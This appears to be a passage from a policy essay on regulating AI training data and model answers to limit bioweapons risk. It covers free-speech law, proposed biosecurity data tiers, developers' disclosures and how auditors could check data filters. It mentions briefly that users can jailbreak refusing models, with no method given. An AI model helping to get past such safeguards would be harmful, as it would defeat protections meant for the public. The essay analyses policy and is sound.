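*Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), by Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, had taken the opposite view, largely because of the rights of users. The Supreme Court held in 1965 that Americans could receive political mail from abroad without having to ask the post office for it, and it relied on the readers' rights rather than the foreign senders'. It isn't obvious why readers' rights should count for less when the sender is a machine. Courts have hardly begun to decide the question. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech.

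Salib's point about intention is persuasive for an answer that gets past a company's safeguards, but weaker for what the company does on purpose. A developer that writes a long document on what its model should and shouldn't discuss is making choices rather like an editor's. Whether the model's answers count as speech matters less for weapons than for politics, though, because even a court that treated them as speech might uphold a narrow ban on instructions for starting a pandemic.

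### Rules on data and rules on answers

A government could defend a rule on training data by arguing that it regulates how companies build a product, without taking away anyone's access to the H5N1 paper or having officials block answers. That argument might not be enough, because a rule against training on certain virology singles out a subject, and courts are suspicious of laws that do this. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of prescription records for marketing drugs, reasoning that creating and sharing information is speech.

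If a court applied its strictest test, the government would have to show that no less restrictive rule would work. The company behind a closed model would point to output controls as a less restrictive rule, because they leave the knowledge available to a vaccine laboratory. Output controls aren't a real alternative for an open-weight model, and the other obvious option is to ban publication entirely. The same rule on training data could therefore be easier to defend for open-weight models than for closed ones, although the publisher might reply that the government was deciding what a publication may contain.

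A rule on a model's answers can be much narrower than a rule on what it learns, but it directly affects what readers receive. If it required companies to screen every answer for forbidden content, opponents would compare it to the order against *The Progressive*, because courts are especially hostile to restraints imposed before anyone has spoken.

A government could also use either kind of control to suppress political ideas. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026), a position paper, rates run-time controls as the easiest for a censor to use, because they need little computing power and are simple to change. Retraining a model on altered pretraining data is feasible only for well-resourced actors, but it has a deeper effect. A user might jailbreak a model that refuses to discuss a massacre, but a model that never learned of the massacre can't describe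 it unless someone supplies the facts. A law that let officials add subjects to a list of forbidden training data would need strict limits on what they could add.

### Proposals to restrict biological data

Several proposals from 2026 would act before a developer collects anything. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels by how much each type might help an AI model learn dangerous abilities:

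- Level 0 is the vast majority of biological data, with no restrictions.
- Level 1 includes the genetic sequences of viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi.
- Level 2 includes data on how animal viruses cross between species.
- Level 3 includes data on how easily human viruses spread, how severe they are, and how they evade immunity or treatment.
- Level 4 covers variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more transmissible, more severe or better at evading immunity than known natural strains.

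The measurements behind the H5N1 paper could well belong in level 4, because they link particular mutations to airborne spread. But the framework covers only newly created data, so it would apply to future experiments of this kind and not to the published paper.

At the higher levels, researchers would run their code on the data inside a secure computing environment, and only checked results could leave. They could not take out the raw weights of a model trained there on high-hazard data. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest planting decoy files, such as one for a protein that could never fold, so that anyone who opened one would reveal a possible breach.

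The framework is partly meant to help publishers of open weights. If the data needed to retrain a filtered model were controlled, releasing the weights would be less worrying, although much of that data is already public. The framework also assumes that models need laboratory measurements of what a virus does, but Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If models can learn enough from sequences, the framework's levels would need revising.

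Scientists may worry more about delay. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the levels would have worked in the pandemic's first days. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. This exception is sensible, but somebody has to decide when an outbreak is significant. Chinese scientists released the first coronavirus genome in January 2020, when officials had confirmed only a few dozen cases, and vaccine developers started work within days.

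The research organization RAND also recommends tiered access, as one of nine measures against AI-enabled bioweapons. Steph Guerra, lead author of the recommendations, told Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, that open data from universities and research institutes is the greater concern because drug companies already keep much of their data private. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) instead proposes checking the people who use a finished model. This leaves the data open and works only while someone controls access to the tool. Axios reports that the White House's Genesis Mission aims to train AI on huge scientific datasets, so federal officials may be reluctant to restrict much of that data.

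### What developers disclose

No government requires companies to filter out hazardous knowledge, but GovAI's August 2026 survey lists such filtering as a current practice. Companies differ in how much they disclose about it. OpenAI disclosed its biosecurity filtering, while Moonshot disclosed its measures and also published hacking scores with and without them, which gives readers some idea of how effective the measures were.

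A company that says it filters harmful content from its training data may not have removed dangerous knowledge. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, and its safety chapter begins by listing "pretraining data filtering for harmful content" as part of the company's work. Reflection removed duplicates, sexual and other "not safe for work" material, and sensitive personal information. It left filters aimed at individual harms for future models, so there is no sign that it removed weapons-related biology from Beam's training data.

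Reflection therefore protects Beam against that kind of misuse mainly by training it to refuse. In the company's tests, the model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. It scored 48.5% on a test of routine laboratory biology, on which 33% is enough to beat the median expert. Reflection still rated the biological risk as "Limited" because it compared Beam with similar open-weight models already available, a standard by which each release makes the next one easier to justify.

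Reflection published enough for a careful reader to notice the gap. In the EU, signatories to the safety chapter must give the AI Office more, including a description of the training data, every safety measure and its limitations, and at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. But a regulator still has to take the description on trust. In *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering*, Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) complain that this system "relies exclusively on trust rather than technical verification", with checks only after somebody reports or detects an infringement. They are writing about copyright, where an author might at least recognize a stolen passage, whereas no owner is looking for a virology paper that was missed.

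Outsiders can test some claims using only the model. Anyone can question an open-weight model about a supposedly missing subject, or retrain it to see whether it learns the subject suspiciously fast. For closed models, under the EU chapter, companies should give independent evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards, so that refusals don't hide the model's knowledge. But these tests measure knowledge rather than training data, and a model may have inferred the answers from documents that any reasonable filter would keep.

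An auditor needs the training data to check the filter itself. In the earlier invented example, the stricter filter left 4,000 hazardous documents among roughly 380 million. An auditor would have to draw about 285,000 documents at random for a 95% chance of including at least one hazardous document, and would then have to recognize it. Software could do most of that reading, but the company would have to give the auditor access and keep a record of exactly what it trained on.
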